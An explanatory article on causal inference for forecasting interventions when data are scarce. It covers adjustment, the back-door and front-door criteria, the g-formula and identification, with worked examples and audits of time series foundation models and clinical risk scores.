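# Causal models for forecasting when data are scarce

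## Predicting what will happen and predicting what an action will do

A causal model describes which things in a system influence which others, and by what rule. Forecasters use causal models to predict the result of an action, such as a price cut, a new drug or a change in the law. They need these models most when they have few or no records of the action's past results.

Most forecasting doesn't use a causal model. An insurer, for example, finds out what past customers who had heart attacks had in common and charges new customers accordingly. The insurer assumes that the system will keep working as it did when the insurer collected the records. This kind of prediction is a passive forecast, written P(Y | X = x), the probability of an outcome Y among the cases where X happens to have the value x.

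A forecast under intervention predicts the outcome if someone sets X to x from outside, whatever value X would otherwise have had. The usual notation, P(Y | do(X = x)), comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl (2009) explained in *Causal inference in statistics* that it stands for how often the outcome would occur if somebody enforced X = x on the whole population, which is what a randomised experiment normally measures.

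*Introduction to Causal Inference* (Spirtes, 2010) illustrates how much the two kinds of prediction can differ. Suppose people who drink a glass or two of red wine a day have fewer heart attacks, but only because their social and economic position leads them both to drink moderately and to live healthily in other ways. An insurer can still use wine drinking to set premiums, because it predicts heart attacks whether or not it prevents any. A health official who plans to pay people to drink wine can't rely on the current heart attack rate among drinkers, because the payments would attract people from other social and economic positions and change that rate. Social position is a confounder here, a common cause of the action and the outcome that makes them move together even if neither affects the other.

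### A shop that cuts its prices

In a made-up example, half of a shop's weeks are busy and half are slow. The owner tends to cut prices when trade is bad, and does so in 20% of busy weeks and 80% of slow ones. In a busy week the chance of selling out is 0.7 at the normal price and 0.8 with a cut. In a slow week it is 0.2 at the normal price and 0.3 with a cut. A cut therefore adds 0.1 to the chance of selling out in either kind of week.

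A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. The shop's graph has three arrows: from the kind of week to the price, from the kind of week to selling out, and from the price to selling out. Each variable has a mechanism, the rule by which its direct causes and chance produce its value. The mechanism for the price is the owner's habit of cutting it in 20% or 80% of weeks, depending on the kind of week. The graph and the mechanisms together form a structural causal model. The shop's model is complete, so anyone could simulate the shop from the numbers above. A hundred typical weeks look like this.

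| Kind of week | Price | Weeks | Weeks that sell out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | Cut | 10 | 8 |
| Busy | Normal | 40 | 28 |
| Slow | Cut | 40 | 12 |
| Slow | Normal | 10 | 2 |

Fifty of these weeks have a price cut, and 20 of those sell out, so seeing a cut predicts a sell-out with probability 0.40. Of the fifty weeks without a cut, 30 sell out, so seeing no cut predicts a sell-out with probability 0.60.

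If the owner cuts the price every week, the model replaces one mechanism, the owner's old pricing habit, with a fixed price and leaves the others unchanged. Of the fifty busy weeks, 40 sell out, and of the fifty slow weeks, 15 do, so the probability of selling out is 0.55. If the owner never cuts the price, 35 busy weeks and 10 slow weeks sell out, and the probability is 0.45.

All four numbers are correct. A supplier who has no say over prices, sees a price cut in the shop window and wants to know whether the shop will need more stock should use 0.40. Over the years, the shop will sell out in 40% of such weeks as long as the owner keeps to the old habit, so a supplier who used 0.55 would send too much. The owner, who is choosing between cutting every week and never cutting, needs 0.55 and 0.45. An owner who used the supplier's numbers would conclude that a cut lowers the chance of selling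 out by 0.20, when it raises it by 0.10. The mistake is to treat the cut as the cause of poor sales, when under the old habit it was mostly a sign of a slow week.

The only thing that differs between the two calculations is the mix of weeks. Among weeks with a cut under the old habit, 20% are busy. Among all weeks, 50% are. Averaging the outcome over the natural mix, as the owner's calculation did, is called adjustment. The gap also closes for a supplier who knows what kind of week it is: in a busy week with a cut the chance is 0.8, whether the owner cut out of habit or on principle. (The calculation does assume that the other mechanisms survive the new policy. If customers learn that there's a cut every week and stop hurrying in, 0.55 is wrong too.)

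Passive forecasts serve many purposes well. Lin, Sperrin and colleagues (2020), in *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions*, warned against interpreting ordinary medical prediction models causally, and added that many applications don't require a causal interpretation. The problem arises when someone uses such a model to choose a treatment. Current software makes this kind of mistake easy. Time series foundation models are large forecasting models trained on many series so that they can forecast a new one without further training, and some now accept a planned future price as an input. A user can enter two plans and compare the forecasts. Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, tested four such models and found that the difference between the forecasts reflected the association in the records, not the effect of the plan.

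### The same reversal over time

Forecasts usually concern systems with feedback, where the two kinds of forecast can differ even without an outside common cause such as the busy season. Gische, West and Voelkle (2020), in *Forecasting Causal Effects of Interventions versus Predicting Future Outcomes*, simulated blood insulin and glucose in healthy adults at four successive times, basing the strength of each influence on an earlier study. In the simulation, each unit of insulin lowers the next glucose reading by 0.6 mg/dl. Glucose raises later insulin, and high glucose tends to persist.

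Suppose a person's insulin is one standard deviation (11.48 units) above that person's average. If the person has only measured it, the best prediction for the next glucose reading is 19.63 mg/dl above average, because insulin that high usually means glucose was already high. If a doctor has set insulin to that level, the prediction is 6.89 mg/dl below average, because each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 0.6 mg/dl. When insulin is only measured, each unit goes with a rise of 1.71 mg/dl, which combines the causal effect of −0.6 with 2.31 from earlier readings that influence both insulin and glucose.

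The two forecasts also differ in their uncertainty. With no information about insulin, glucose has a standard deviation of about 25 mg/dl. Measuring insulin reduces this to about 16, but setting insulin raises it to about 31 because the doctor has suspended the body's own regulation of glucose for that step. A forecaster who uses a passive forecast's error margin for an action can therefore be overconfident even if the central estimate is right. Gische and colleagues knew their causal graph was right because they built the system themselves, but someone working with real patients would have to assume one.

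### What more data can and cannot fix

Researchers long disagreed about whether anyone could forecast the effect of an action from passive records alone. The geneticist Sewall Wright was combining equations with causal diagrams as early as 1921, but in 1977 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey still endorsed a remark, which they loosely credited to George Box, that to find out what happens when you disturb a complex system, you have to disturb it. In *Inference, Intervention, and Prediction*, Spirtes and Glymour (1994) made the disagreement more precise by asking what a forecaster can predict from the causal structure and the frequency of each combination of values. They concluded that the forecaster can predict the effects of interventions. For example, a forecaster who knows that smoking causes lung cancer and that the two have no common cause can use their frequencies to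 predict how much stopping people from smoking would reduce the disease. The frequencies alone are not enough to tell whether it would reduce the disease at all.

The shop example illustrates the negative half of that claim. Suppose the owner records only the price and whether the shop sold out, not whether the week was busy or slow. Enough years of records would give the exact probability of selling out, 0.40 in weeks with a price cut and 0.60 in weeks without one. The model above would produce those records, but so would a shop where every week is alike, the owner decides on cuts by coin toss, and a cut puts customers off because they suspect the goods are stale. Ordering a cut every week would lead to a sell-out 55% of the time in the first shop and 40% in the second. More years of the same records would not help anyone tell which shop they came from.

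A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the available kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it exactly. The economist Tjalling Koopmans introduced the term in 1949 to separate sampling error from failures of identification, and Manski (2022) draws much the same distinction in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*. More observations reduce sampling error, but error from a failure of identification can be reduced only by stronger assumptions or a different kind of data.

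If the owner notes the kind of week, the estimated effect of a cut, after adjustment, centres on the true value of +0.10, with a standard error of roughly 0.14 after one year of records and 0.045 after ten. One year is too short to be sure even of the sign, but more records solve the problem. If the owner doesn't note the kind of week and simply compares weeks with and without a cut, the standard errors are almost the same, about 0.14 and 0.043, but the estimate closes in on −0.20. Nothing in the statistical output would warn the owner, since the error bars shrink in both cases. Pearl made a related point about Bayesian analysis, which starts from prior probabilities and updates them on data. He argued that the influence of a prior about an ordinary statistical parameter tends to fade as the sample grows, but the influence of a causal assumption stays substantial at any sample size.

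Even when data don't identify a quantity, they may limit it to a range. Without the note on busy and slow weeks, the owner still knows that 20 weeks in every hundred had a cut and sold out. The fifty weeks without a cut might all have sold out with one, or none of them might have. So the chance of selling out under a cut every week lies between 0.20 and 0.70, and by the same reasoning the chance under no cuts lies between 0.30 and 0.80. These ranges overlap too much to show whether cutting helps, but they don't overstate what the data show. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) argued that researchers should report such ranges more often, instead of adopting assumptions they can't defend to reach a single number.

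### Three kinds of scarcity

"Scarce data" can mean three different things, and the sample size reveals only one of them.

The shop has few observations of busy weeks with a price cut, because they happen only about once in ten weeks. A year of records contains around five, and a three-month record has a one in four chance of containing none. The owner can wait for more weeks, or can assume something about the pattern, for instance that a cut adds the same amount in busy weeks as in slow ones, and fill the gap from the slow weeks. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, pointed out that a forecast made the second way depends on the assumed pattern being right.

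Suppose the owner has a rule never to cut prices in busy weeks. However long the records run, they will contain no busy week with a cut. This violates overlap, the condition that every relevant kind of case sometimes had the action and sometimes went without it. The effect of a cut in busy weeks is therefore not identified without a further assumption. The owner can still forecast a policy of cutting prices in every slow week and no busy one, because the records include slow weeks with cuts and busy weeks without them. Under that policy, the probability of selling out is 0.50.

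A forecaster can't tell from an empty cell in the records which of these two situations applies. Zivich and colleagues gave an invented sample of 246 people in which all 15 members of one subgroup had taken the action under study. If everyone in that subgroup must take it, a larger sample won't help, but if one in a hundred doesn't, a larger sample will eventually include some of those people. The forecaster needs outside knowledge to tell the two situations apart, such as the fact that doctors don't knowingly give penicillin to allergic patients.

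A more extreme case is an action that nobody has tried, such as a half-price sale in a shop that has never cut prices by more than 10%. *CovNovBench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting models, calls this covariate novelty, meaning that a planned price or treatment takes a value absent from the history of the series. Any forecast for the half-price sale rests on an assumption about how the effect grows with the size of the cut. If that assumption is untenable, Manski calls the result wishful extrapolation. Such forecasts are also hard to check because, as *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) notes, real data seldom include the outcome under a newly chosen setting.

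Data can be scarce because a variable is missing, as in the shop whose records don't show which weeks were busy. Even a huge dataset covering every price would not be enough to estimate the effect of a price cut, because it would leave out the confounder. The owner could start recording which weeks are busy, or work it out from another source. Alternatively, the owner could toss a coin each week to set the price. Busy and slow weeks would then get price cuts equally often, and the sell-out rate in weeks with a cut would settle at 0.55 without anyone needing to know which weeks were busy.

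A retail chain with ten million receipts has plenty of data to forecast next week's sales at current prices. If those receipts show only one price for each product and the chain has no record of local conditions, it has almost no data to estimate the effect of a price change.

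## Computing the forecast from a causal graph

The shop owner's forecast for a price cut came from a model in which every mechanism was known. The same calculation works for any causal graph without loops. It often works even when the forecaster knows only the arrows and has observational data on some of the variables.

### Deleting one mechanism

Suppose Z influences both X and Y, and X influences Y. Chance produces Z, then Z and chance produce X, and then X, Z and chance produce Y. The probability of any combination of values is therefore a product with one factor for each mechanism:

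P(z, x, y) = P(z) × P(x | z) × P(y | x, z)

In a bigger graph, each variable still contributes one factor, the probability of its value given the values of its direct causes. Each missing arrow is an assumption, because it keeps one variable out of another's factor. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, discussed a study of whether fumigating soil raises oat yields by killing eelworms. His graph has no arrow from the eelworms present before fumigation to the oats, because he assumed that those worms affect the yield only through the number left afterwards. Researchers usually can't test an assumption like that with passive data.

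If someone sets X to x from outside, Z no longer influences X. The forecaster deletes the factor P(x | z) and leaves the others alone:

P(z, y | do(x)) = P(z) × P(y | x, z)

Summing over the possible values of Z gives the adjustment formula:

P(y | do(x)) = sum over z of P(y | x, z) × P(z)

The passive forecast, P(y | x), is the same sum with P(z | x) in place of P(z). In the shop, that was the difference between counting 50% of weeks as busy and counting 20%. Pearl credits the idea of "wiping out" an equation to a 1960 paper by the economists Robert Strotz and Herman Wold.

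Deleting a factor is the same as dividing the original product by it, so a forecaster can also get the answer by counting each recorded case that got action x 1/P(x | z) times. If one kind of case gets the action only 1% of the time, each record of that kind with the action counts a hundred times, and a few such records can determine the forecast. If that kind of case never gets the action, overlap fails and there are no records to reweight.

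The deletion is valid even when some variables are hidden. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) gives a formula that also sums over the hidden variables. But a forecaster can't estimate a factor for an unmeasured variable, so the practical problem is to find enough measured variables to compute the forecast.

### Choosing what to adjust for

Adjusting for every direct cause of X always works, but a forecaster may not have data on them all and may not need them all. Pearl's back-door criterion tests whether a set of variables is enough. The set must contain no direct or indirect effect of X, and it must block every path between X and Y that has an arrow pointing into X. A path is any chain of arrows, whichever way they point. Adjusting for a variable along a path blocks the path, unless the arrows on both sides point into that variable. In that case the path is already blocked,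 and adjusting for the variable or one of its effects can open it.

In the insulin simulation by Gische and colleagues, every back-door path passes through the current glucose reading, so adjusting for that one variable is enough. Adding it to a regression of the next glucose reading on insulin changes the insulin coefficient from 1.71 to the true effect, −0.6.

Adjusting for a variable that the action affects does harm in two ways. If the variable lies on the route from action to outcome, adjusting for it removes part of the effect. For example, comparing fumigated and unfumigated plots with equal numbers of surviving eelworms leaves out whatever the fumigant achieved by killing eelworms. Adjusting also does harm, though less obviously, when the variable isn't on that route. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), by Miguel Hernán and James Robins, describes an invented trial of 32,000 people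 with HIV. A coin toss decides who gets treatment at the start. A month later, doctors measure each person's CD4 count, which is lower when the immune system is weaker, and at the end they score each person's health.

| Treated at the start | CD4 count after a month | People | Average health score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | High | 4,000 | 84 |
| No | Low | 12,000 | 52 |
| Yes | High | 8,000 | 76 |
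| Yes | Low | 8,000 | 44 |

The treated and untreated groups both average 60, and the example is constructed so that treatment has no effect on the final score. Yet treated people score 8 points lower than untreated people among those with high CD4 counts, and also among those with low counts. Treatment raises the CD4 count, as does having less immune damage, which was not measured. A treated person with a high count may have needed the drug to reach it, while an untreated person with a high count probably had little damage to begin with. Comparing people with equal counts therefore compares treated people with more damage to untreated people with less.

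The back-door criterion rules out adjusting for any effect of the action X, which is slightly stricter than necessary. *Complete Graphical Characterization and Construction of Adjustment Sets in Markov Equivalence Classes* (2016) gives a complete criterion that rules out fewer variables. The extra variables it allows are by-products of the action that play no part in how it affects the outcome, so a forecaster usually loses little by leaving them out.

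### When no adjustment works

Sometimes no set of measured variables passes the test. In Pearl's example, a hidden genotype might cause both a craving for nicotine and lung cancer. Suppose that smoking causes cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs, and that the genotype has no direct influence on tar. Then a forecaster can work out smoking's effect on cancer in two steps.

This example uses made-up numbers, with cancer rates set far too high to keep the arithmetic easy. In it, half of all people smoke, and 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have tar deposits.

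| | Cancer rate with tar | Cancer rate without tar |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 44% | 34% |
| Non-smokers | 26% | 16% |

In the table, 43% of smokers and 17% of non-smokers get cancer, a gap of 26 points. Nothing confounds smoking and tar, so if everyone smoked, 90% would have tar. Adjusting for smoking blocks the only back-door path between tar and cancer, and gives a cancer rate of 35% with tar and 25% without. If everyone smoked, the rate would therefore be 0.9 × 35% + 0.1 × 25% = 34%. If nobody did, it would be 26%, so smoking adds 8 points. The forecaster gets this answer without observing the genotype, and it is correct for the model behind the table, in which tar adds 10 points, the genotype adds 30, and 80% of smokers but only 20% of non-smokers carry it. The calculation depends heavily on smokers without tar and non-smokers with it, who together make up a tenth of the records, and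 it assumes that smoking affects cancer only through tar.

Pearl's do-calculus is a set of three rules for deriving such formulas from a graph.

- A forecaster may drop an observation if, in the graph without the arrows into the variables being set, it adds no information about the outcome to what the other known variables provide.
- A forecaster may treat a variable that someone sets as one that someone merely observes, if the other known variables block all its back-door paths to the outcome.
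- A forecaster may ignore an action if no open path connects it to the outcome once the arrows into it are gone. (There is a refinement for cases where one of the known variables is itself an effect of the action.)

The aim is to apply these rules until no "do" remains, because what is left can be estimated from passive records. The rules find every effect that is identified, as Huang and Valtorta (2012) showed in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*. Pearl didn't know this in 1995. His *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) dates that result, and a parallel one by Ilya Shpitser and Pearl, to 2006, and describes fast algorithms that do the search. If one of these algorithms fails, any other analysis of the same variables under the same graph will fail too. The forecaster then needs another variable, a stronger assumption such as straight-line relationships, or an experiment.

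Researchers can sometimes estimate the effect of X by experimenting on another variable. For example, if they can't control people's cholesterol, they can randomise diets to estimate cholesterol's effect on heart disease, provided that diet affects heart disease only through cholesterol and that no unmeasured factor influences both cholesterol and heart disease.

### Effects that build up over time

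In a time series, each variable at each time is a separate point in the graph. A feedback loop, such as glucose raising insulin and insulin lowering glucose, becomes a chain that runs forward in time, and the same rules apply. Setting X at one time deletes only the arrows into X at that time. Consider this system:

Y(t) = 0.5 Y(t−1) + X(t) + Z(t−1) + noise

Z(t−1) also affects X(t), as in the model Bai used to generate test data. Z(t−1) is therefore a confounder, which creates a back-door path between X(t) and Y(t). If X also depends on its own past, there is another back-door path through Y(t−1). Regressing Y(t) on X(t), Y(t−1) and Z(t−1) blocks both paths.

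If someone raises X by 1 for a single period, Y rises by 1 in that period. Half of Y carries over to each next period, so the later effects are 0.5, 0.25 and so on. If someone raises X by 1 permanently, each period adds 1 to half of the previous effect, so the effects on Y are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2.

To forecast Y itself, the forecaster also needs a forecast of Z. A passive forecast is enough here because Z is a cause of X, not an effect of it, so changing X won't affect Z's future values. Suppose Y is now 4 and Z is 1, and the forecaster expects Z to be 0 afterwards.

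| | Next period | Two periods ahead | Three periods ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y if X is held at 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Y if X is held at 1 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Difference | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 |

Leaving Z out of the regression makes the forecast wrong. For example, if Z is pure noise, and X is last period's Z plus independent noise of the same size, the estimated effect of X on Y in the same period is 1.5, and the forecast for a permanent increase in X approaches 3 instead of 2.

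The regression also assumes that X has the same effect at every time. *On Efficient Adjustment for Micro Causal Effects in Summary Causal Graphs* (2025) calls this causal stationarity and notes that a forecaster with only one series needs it in full. If the effect could change every month, a hundred months of records would provide only one observation of each month's effect, rather than a hundred observations of the same effect.

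### Plans that respond to what happens

Many real plans are sequences of actions in which later actions depend on how earlier ones turned out. In the invented HIV trial, doctors give a second round of treatment after a month to 40% of people with high CD4 counts and 80% of people with low ones. The goal is to compare treating everyone twice with never treating anyone.

The CD4 count influences the second treatment and is correlated with the final score through immune damage, so the forecaster has to adjust for it. But the first treatment also affects the count, so ordinary adjustment introduces bias. The true effect of treating people twice rather than never is 0. Without adjustment, people treated twice average 54.7 and people never treated average 68.0, a gap of −13.3. Comparing people with the same count gives a gap of −8.

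The g-formula, which James Robins published in 1986, solves this by deleting the factors for both treatments and keeping the mechanism for the CD4 count. With a₀ and a₁ for the two treatments and l for the count, it is:

average Y under do(a₀, a₁) = sum over l of (average Y given a₀, l, a₁) × P(l | a₀)

The weights are the shares of people who would have high and low counts after the first treatment decision, not the shares in the whole trial. After treatment, half of people have high counts, so treating everyone twice gives 0.5 × 76 + 0.5 × 44 = 60. Without treatment, a quarter have high counts, so never treating gives 0.25 × 84 + 0.75 × 52 = 60. The difference is 0, which is the correct answer.

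The same formula can forecast the outcome of a rule that bases each action on what has been observed so far. *Time-varying confounding in epidemic intervention evaluations* (2025) describes the typical case, in which officials respond to infection numbers that their earlier orders have already changed. Suppose a town starts without restrictions and has a 60% chance of high infections two weeks later. If infections are high, it can expect 40 hospital admissions with restrictions from then on and 70 without. If they are low, it can expect 20 without restrictions. Restricting only when infections are high gives a forecast of 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 20 = 32 admissions, and never restricting gives 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 20 = 50.

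For this to work, the records must contain everything that influenced each decision and also affects the outcome. Forecasting a rule that responds to events can require more information than forecasting a fixed plan. In an example from *Causal Inference*, an unmeasured factor influences both the first treatment and the later CD4 count, but the count doesn't affect the outcome. A forecaster can still compare fixed plans but can't forecast the results of a rule based on the count, because nobody knows what the counts would be if the first treatment were set by intervention.

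With one yes-or-no treatment and one yes-or-no reading each month, ten months allow about a million possible histories, and most datasets contain hardly any of them. Forecasters therefore fit a statistical model for each step and simulate many patients forward under the plan, as *A Perspective on Individualized Treatment Effects Estimation from Time-series Health Data* (2024) describes. *Hypothetical estimands in clinical trials* (2021) points out that the forecast is reliable only if all those models have the right form. *Causal Inference* warns that when treatments vary over time, the fitted version of the g-formula can be wrong even if the treatment has no effect.

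### Spread and the chance of hitting a target

The product of mechanisms gives the whole distribution of the outcome. In a simple model, the forecaster can work out the spread by algebra. In a complicated one, it's easier to simulate thousands of cases with X set and count how many fall in the target range.

In the insulin simulation, the next glucose reading is −0.6 times current insulin, plus 1.2 times current glucose, plus noise with a variance of 40. Without intervention, current glucose contributes 911 to the variance of the next reading and insulin contributes 47. But insulin tends to be high when glucose is high, and it lowers the next reading, which removes 366. With the noise, the total is about 633. When a doctor sets insulin to a fixed value, both the 47 and the −366 disappear and 951 remains, so the standard deviation rises from 25 to 31 mg/dl.

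Gische and colleagues define success as a reading between 40 below and 80 above the person's average. Left alone, the system achieves that 94% of the time. Setting insulin to 11.48 above average lowers the chance to 86%. The best fixed setting puts the expected reading at the middle of the range, 20 above average. That means setting insulin to 33.34 below average, and the chance of success is 94.8%, hardly better than doing nothing. (It is also 2.9 standard deviations below the usual insulin level, where real records would have almost no cases and the straight-line assumption would be doing most of the work.)

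Two changes to the plan make the forecast more precise. If the doctor measures current glucose first, the largest source of variation is known, and the standard deviation falls to about 6. If the doctor adds a fixed dose to whatever insulin the body is producing, instead of forcing insulin to a fixed level, the body's regulation stays in place. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) shows that in linear models, adding a fixed amount shifts the forecast but doesn't change its error variance, so the spread stays at 25.

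Differences between people also widen the forecast. In a version of the simulation where people have different typical levels, a new patient whose insulin is set to one standard deviation above average has a 52% chance of success. For three invented patients whose typical levels the doctor knows, the chances are 27%, 78% and 94%, and the forecast's standard deviation falls from 77 to 31.

### Two models that fit the same records

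All of these calculations start from a graph, but passively collected records may fit more than one graph, as the shop's records did when they left out the kind of week. In model A, X is a coin toss and Y copies X. In model B, a hidden coin toss sets both X and Y, and X has no effect on Y. Under either model, half of the records show X = 1 and Y = 1, and the other half X = 0 and Y = 0.

To set X to 1 in model A, the forecaster deletes the coin toss for X. Y still copies X, so the probability that Y = 1 is 1. In model B, the forecaster deletes the arrow from the hidden coin to X. The coin still sets Y, so the probability is 0.5. Pearl noted that a pair of models like this is enough to prove that an effect isn't identified.

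The records rule out any value below 0.5, because half of the cases have X = 1 and Y = 1. Only an assumption or an intervention can narrow the remaining range from 0.5 to 1. Someone who knows that nothing hidden influences both variables can discard model B, and a single trial in which X is forced to 1 and Y comes out 0 would refute model A. A prior can favour one model, but passive records will never change the odds between them.

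*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for systems of yes-or-no variables. For any method that learns only from passive data, however large the sample, the worst-case error is at least half of the largest disagreement between models that fit the data equally well. With models A and B, a forecast of 0.75 is off by 0.25 whichever model is true, and any other forecast would be further off under one of them.

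The researchers also tested neural networks trained to read 60,000 images of three digits in coloured ink, where the ink's hue always went with the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on new images of the same kind. When the researchers edited one digit at a time, the networks' answers did not match the digits' shapes in 26% of cases, as often as labels based only on hue would have.

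## What goes wrong when a passive forecast is used to choose an action

People usually confuse the two kinds of forecast by accident, when a tool that makes passive forecasts lets them enter an action and returns a number. This mistake is easy to make with forecasting software, medical risk calculators and prediction markets.

### Forecasting software that accepts a plan

Bai audited time series foundation models, measuring how much of the difference between their forecasts for two plans is the effect of the plan. The audit covered Chronos-2 from Amazon, TiRex-2 from NX-AI, TabPFN-TS from Prior Labs and TimesFM-2.5 from Google. TimesFM-2.5 takes only the outcome series as input, so Bai ran it with an add-on that fits a regression on the other variables.

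Bai simulated histories of 512 steps in which raising X by one unit raises Y by one unit. In one version, a variable Z influenced both X and Y. In the other, Bai removed Z's influence on X, as an experimenter would by randomising X. Each model received a history and two plans, one with a higher X than the other. The model's estimate of the effect was the difference between its two first-step forecasts of Y, divided by the difference in X.

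The confounding gap is the average estimate from the confounded histories minus the average estimate from the randomised ones. A model that isolates the effect would estimate 1 from both kinds of history, so its gap would be 0. But a model can also have a gap of 0 without isolating the effect. TimesFM-2.5 without its add-on doesn't use X, so both of its estimates were 0 and its gap was 0.

There is a good reason to expect a gap. A model trained to predict passively collected series as accurately as possible learns P(Y | X = x), because that forecast has the smallest error on such series. To judge the size of the gap, Bai derived a formula for the gap of an ordinary least-squares regression. Suppose the regression has past values of Z but no future ones. It gets the effect of X right, but it also needs the future of Z, and it guesses that from the planned X. Its gap is then

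gap = γ × Cov(Z, X) / Var(X)

where γ is the effect of Z on Y, and the fraction is how much higher Z tends to be when X is one unit higher. If a unit of Z adds one unit to both X and Y, the fraction comes to 0.43 in Bai's system. The regression's forecast therefore rises by 1.43 when someone plans to raise X by one. The error is to treat a plan as evidence about Z, in the way that the shop's supplier could rightly treat a price cut as evidence of a slow week. If the user also supplies the future values of Z, there is nothing left to guess and the gap is 0. A similar formula covers the case where Z is missing from the records altogether.

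| Model | Gap when Z is hidden, as a multiple of the regression's | Share of the gap left after supplying Z's future | Estimate from randomised histories with Z hidden (truth: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.64 | 58% | 0.84 |
| TiRex-2 | 1.34 | 107% | 0.95 |
| TabPFN-TS | 1.00 | 89% | 0.88 |
| TimesFM-2.5 with add-on | 1.26 | 88% | 1.32 |

No model did better than the regression, and three did worse. Y partly carries over from one step to the next, so a long spell of high Z leaves both X and Y high. The forecasts from those three models jumped straight to the level of Y that usually goes with a higher X, although in the simulated system Y would have taken several steps to build up. (Bai fixed the criteria for classifying the models before running them and hadn't allowed for gaps this large, so several results fell outside every category.)

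In another set of simulations, X had no effect on Y. The four models still predicted effects of between 0.44 and 0.72 from confounded histories, but about zero from randomised ones. Longer histories didn't solve the problem. The gap for Chronos-2 was still 0.98 with 2,048 steps and Z hidden.

The models' failure to recover the effect of X from confounded records is unavoidable only when the confounder Z is unavailable. Bai tested this with pairs of simulated systems that produce the same joint pattern of X and Y, but the effect of X is 1 in one system and 0.5, 0.25 or 0 in the other. With Z hidden, no method can tell the two apart, so the models should find no difference in effects. Least squares found none, and Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 found little. When Bai supplied Z, including its future values, least squares recovered 100% of the difference, Chronos-2 75% and TiRex-2 34%.

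Bai could tell whether a history came from a randomised or a confounded system 96% of the time by applying a linear classifier to Chronos-2's internal activations. The size of the true effect could also largely be read from these activations, but this information had little influence on the forecasts.

### Two machines and a repair

The audit also used real data from two laboratory machines whose operators had varied the controls at random. One task was to determine how the load on a wind tunnel's intake fan affects air pressure, with the exhaust fan as the possible confounder. The other was to determine how the current through a red lamp affects a colour sensor in a light tunnel. The random settings make it possible to identify each effect from the whole dataset. But two randomly drifting controls often happen to move together over 576 steps, so a short history can look confounded.

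On the wind tunnel, the estimates from Chronos-2 were 33% to 47% of the true effect, and those from TiRex-2 were about 20%. The estimates hardly changed with the amount of confounding in the stretch, so the models were responding too weakly to the first fan, not adjusting for the second. A model that underreacts can still have a smaller error than a regression, because a regression fitted to a short history can produce a wild estimate. The true effect was 16.4, and the typical error was 10 to 13 for Chronos-2, 34.8 for a regression that had to guess the exhaust fan's future, and 7.9 for a regression that had the settings of both fans.

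Bai then tried to repair Chronos-2 by training it for a few minutes on 3,000 simulated series in which X was randomised. The gap fell by 78% when the model was given only past values of Z and by 82% when it was also given future values. But average error on 200 ordinary hourly series rose by 47% (10% for the median series). Most of this increase came from the model forgetting its earlier training. When Bai mixed in 3,000 artificial series like those in the original training data, average error rose by only 10%, and the gap still fell by more than 80%.

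The successful version that needed the least compute also trained only a small set of added weights and left the original weights unchanged. Over three runs, ordinary error rose by 1.4% on average and the gap fell by 52% and 61%. This met the target Bai had set in advance, which was to remove at least half the gap while increasing error by at most 5%. The success is a little less impressive because this was one of about twenty variants. It also brought the model only to roughly the level of ordinary regression. In simulations where X had no effect and the future of Z was missing, the estimate fell from 0.47 to 0.41, while regression gave 0.42. On the light tunnel, the repaired model overestimated the true effect by 15% to 52%.

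### When the history is already an experiment

*WhatIf-Bench* tests a weakness other than confounding. It takes 100 series from simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks, and imposes known effects on them. In each history, one or more settings change temporarily several times, and the task is to forecast the series during one further change. The benchmark's designers chose the settings themselves, so the system's state did not influence the choice.

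Half of the 37,665 tasks repeat a past change, and the other half go beyond anything in the history. For example, if the highest past setting was eight times the normal value, the new one was 13 to 20 times normal. The benchmark scores a model by how much it reduces error compared with a forecast that repeats the last value.

| Model | Repeated settings | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (language model) | 85% | 50% |
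| TS-ICL (time series foundation model) | 80% | 24% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 65% | 7% |
| Linear regression | 49% | −7% |

The new cases were even harder when several settings changed at once. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 75% with one setting and 19% with five. Each time the settings changed, they all pushed the outcome in the same direction, so the history gave little information about their separate effects. A model needs to know those effects when each setting moves to a new value, but not when an old combination comes back.

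More data helped here, unlike in Bai's confounded histories. Claude Opus 4.8's score on new settings rose from 24% to 58% as the number of past changes went from 1 to 64.

### Risk scores built on treated patients

A doctor deciding on a treatment would ideally know the patient's risk with and without it. Most clinical risk models can't estimate either risk because they were trained on records in which some patients had already received the treatment (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025, *The Risks of Risk Assessment*).

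Some developers enter the treatment as one more predictor. PREDICT, a model built on the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, estimates the five-year risk of heart disease and stroke, and one of its inputs is whether the person takes medication for blood pressure. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes, takes the medication and has a systolic blood pressure of 120, it gives a risk of 15%. Changing only the medication input to "no" gives 11%. This doesn't show that stopping the drug would cut her risk by four percentage points. People on the drug usually have a history of high blood pressure, which raises their risk and isn't in the model. A reading of 120 probably also means something different in a person who needs a drug to reach it, much like a high CD4 count in the HIV trial.

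Models also mislead when they include consequences of the factor under study. In a model of COVID-19 deaths fitted to the records of 17 million British adults, smokers had a lower death rate than non-smokers with the same other characteristics, including lung disease, which smoking causes. The researchers had warned against interpreting this as causal, but some policymakers took smoking to be protective, and France nearly left smokers out of its measures to shield people at high risk.

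Another approach is to use only untreated patients, or only treated ones, but this moves the confounding into the choice of patients. A version of PREDICT built only on people without the medication would probably still give the woman about 11%, because those people were healthier to begin with. The approach is still common. One review found 58 models that predict outcomes for patients on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation, in which a machine takes over the work of the heart or lungs. All 58 used only patients who had been put on the machine, although the stated main aim of 11 of the studies was to help decide whom to put on it.

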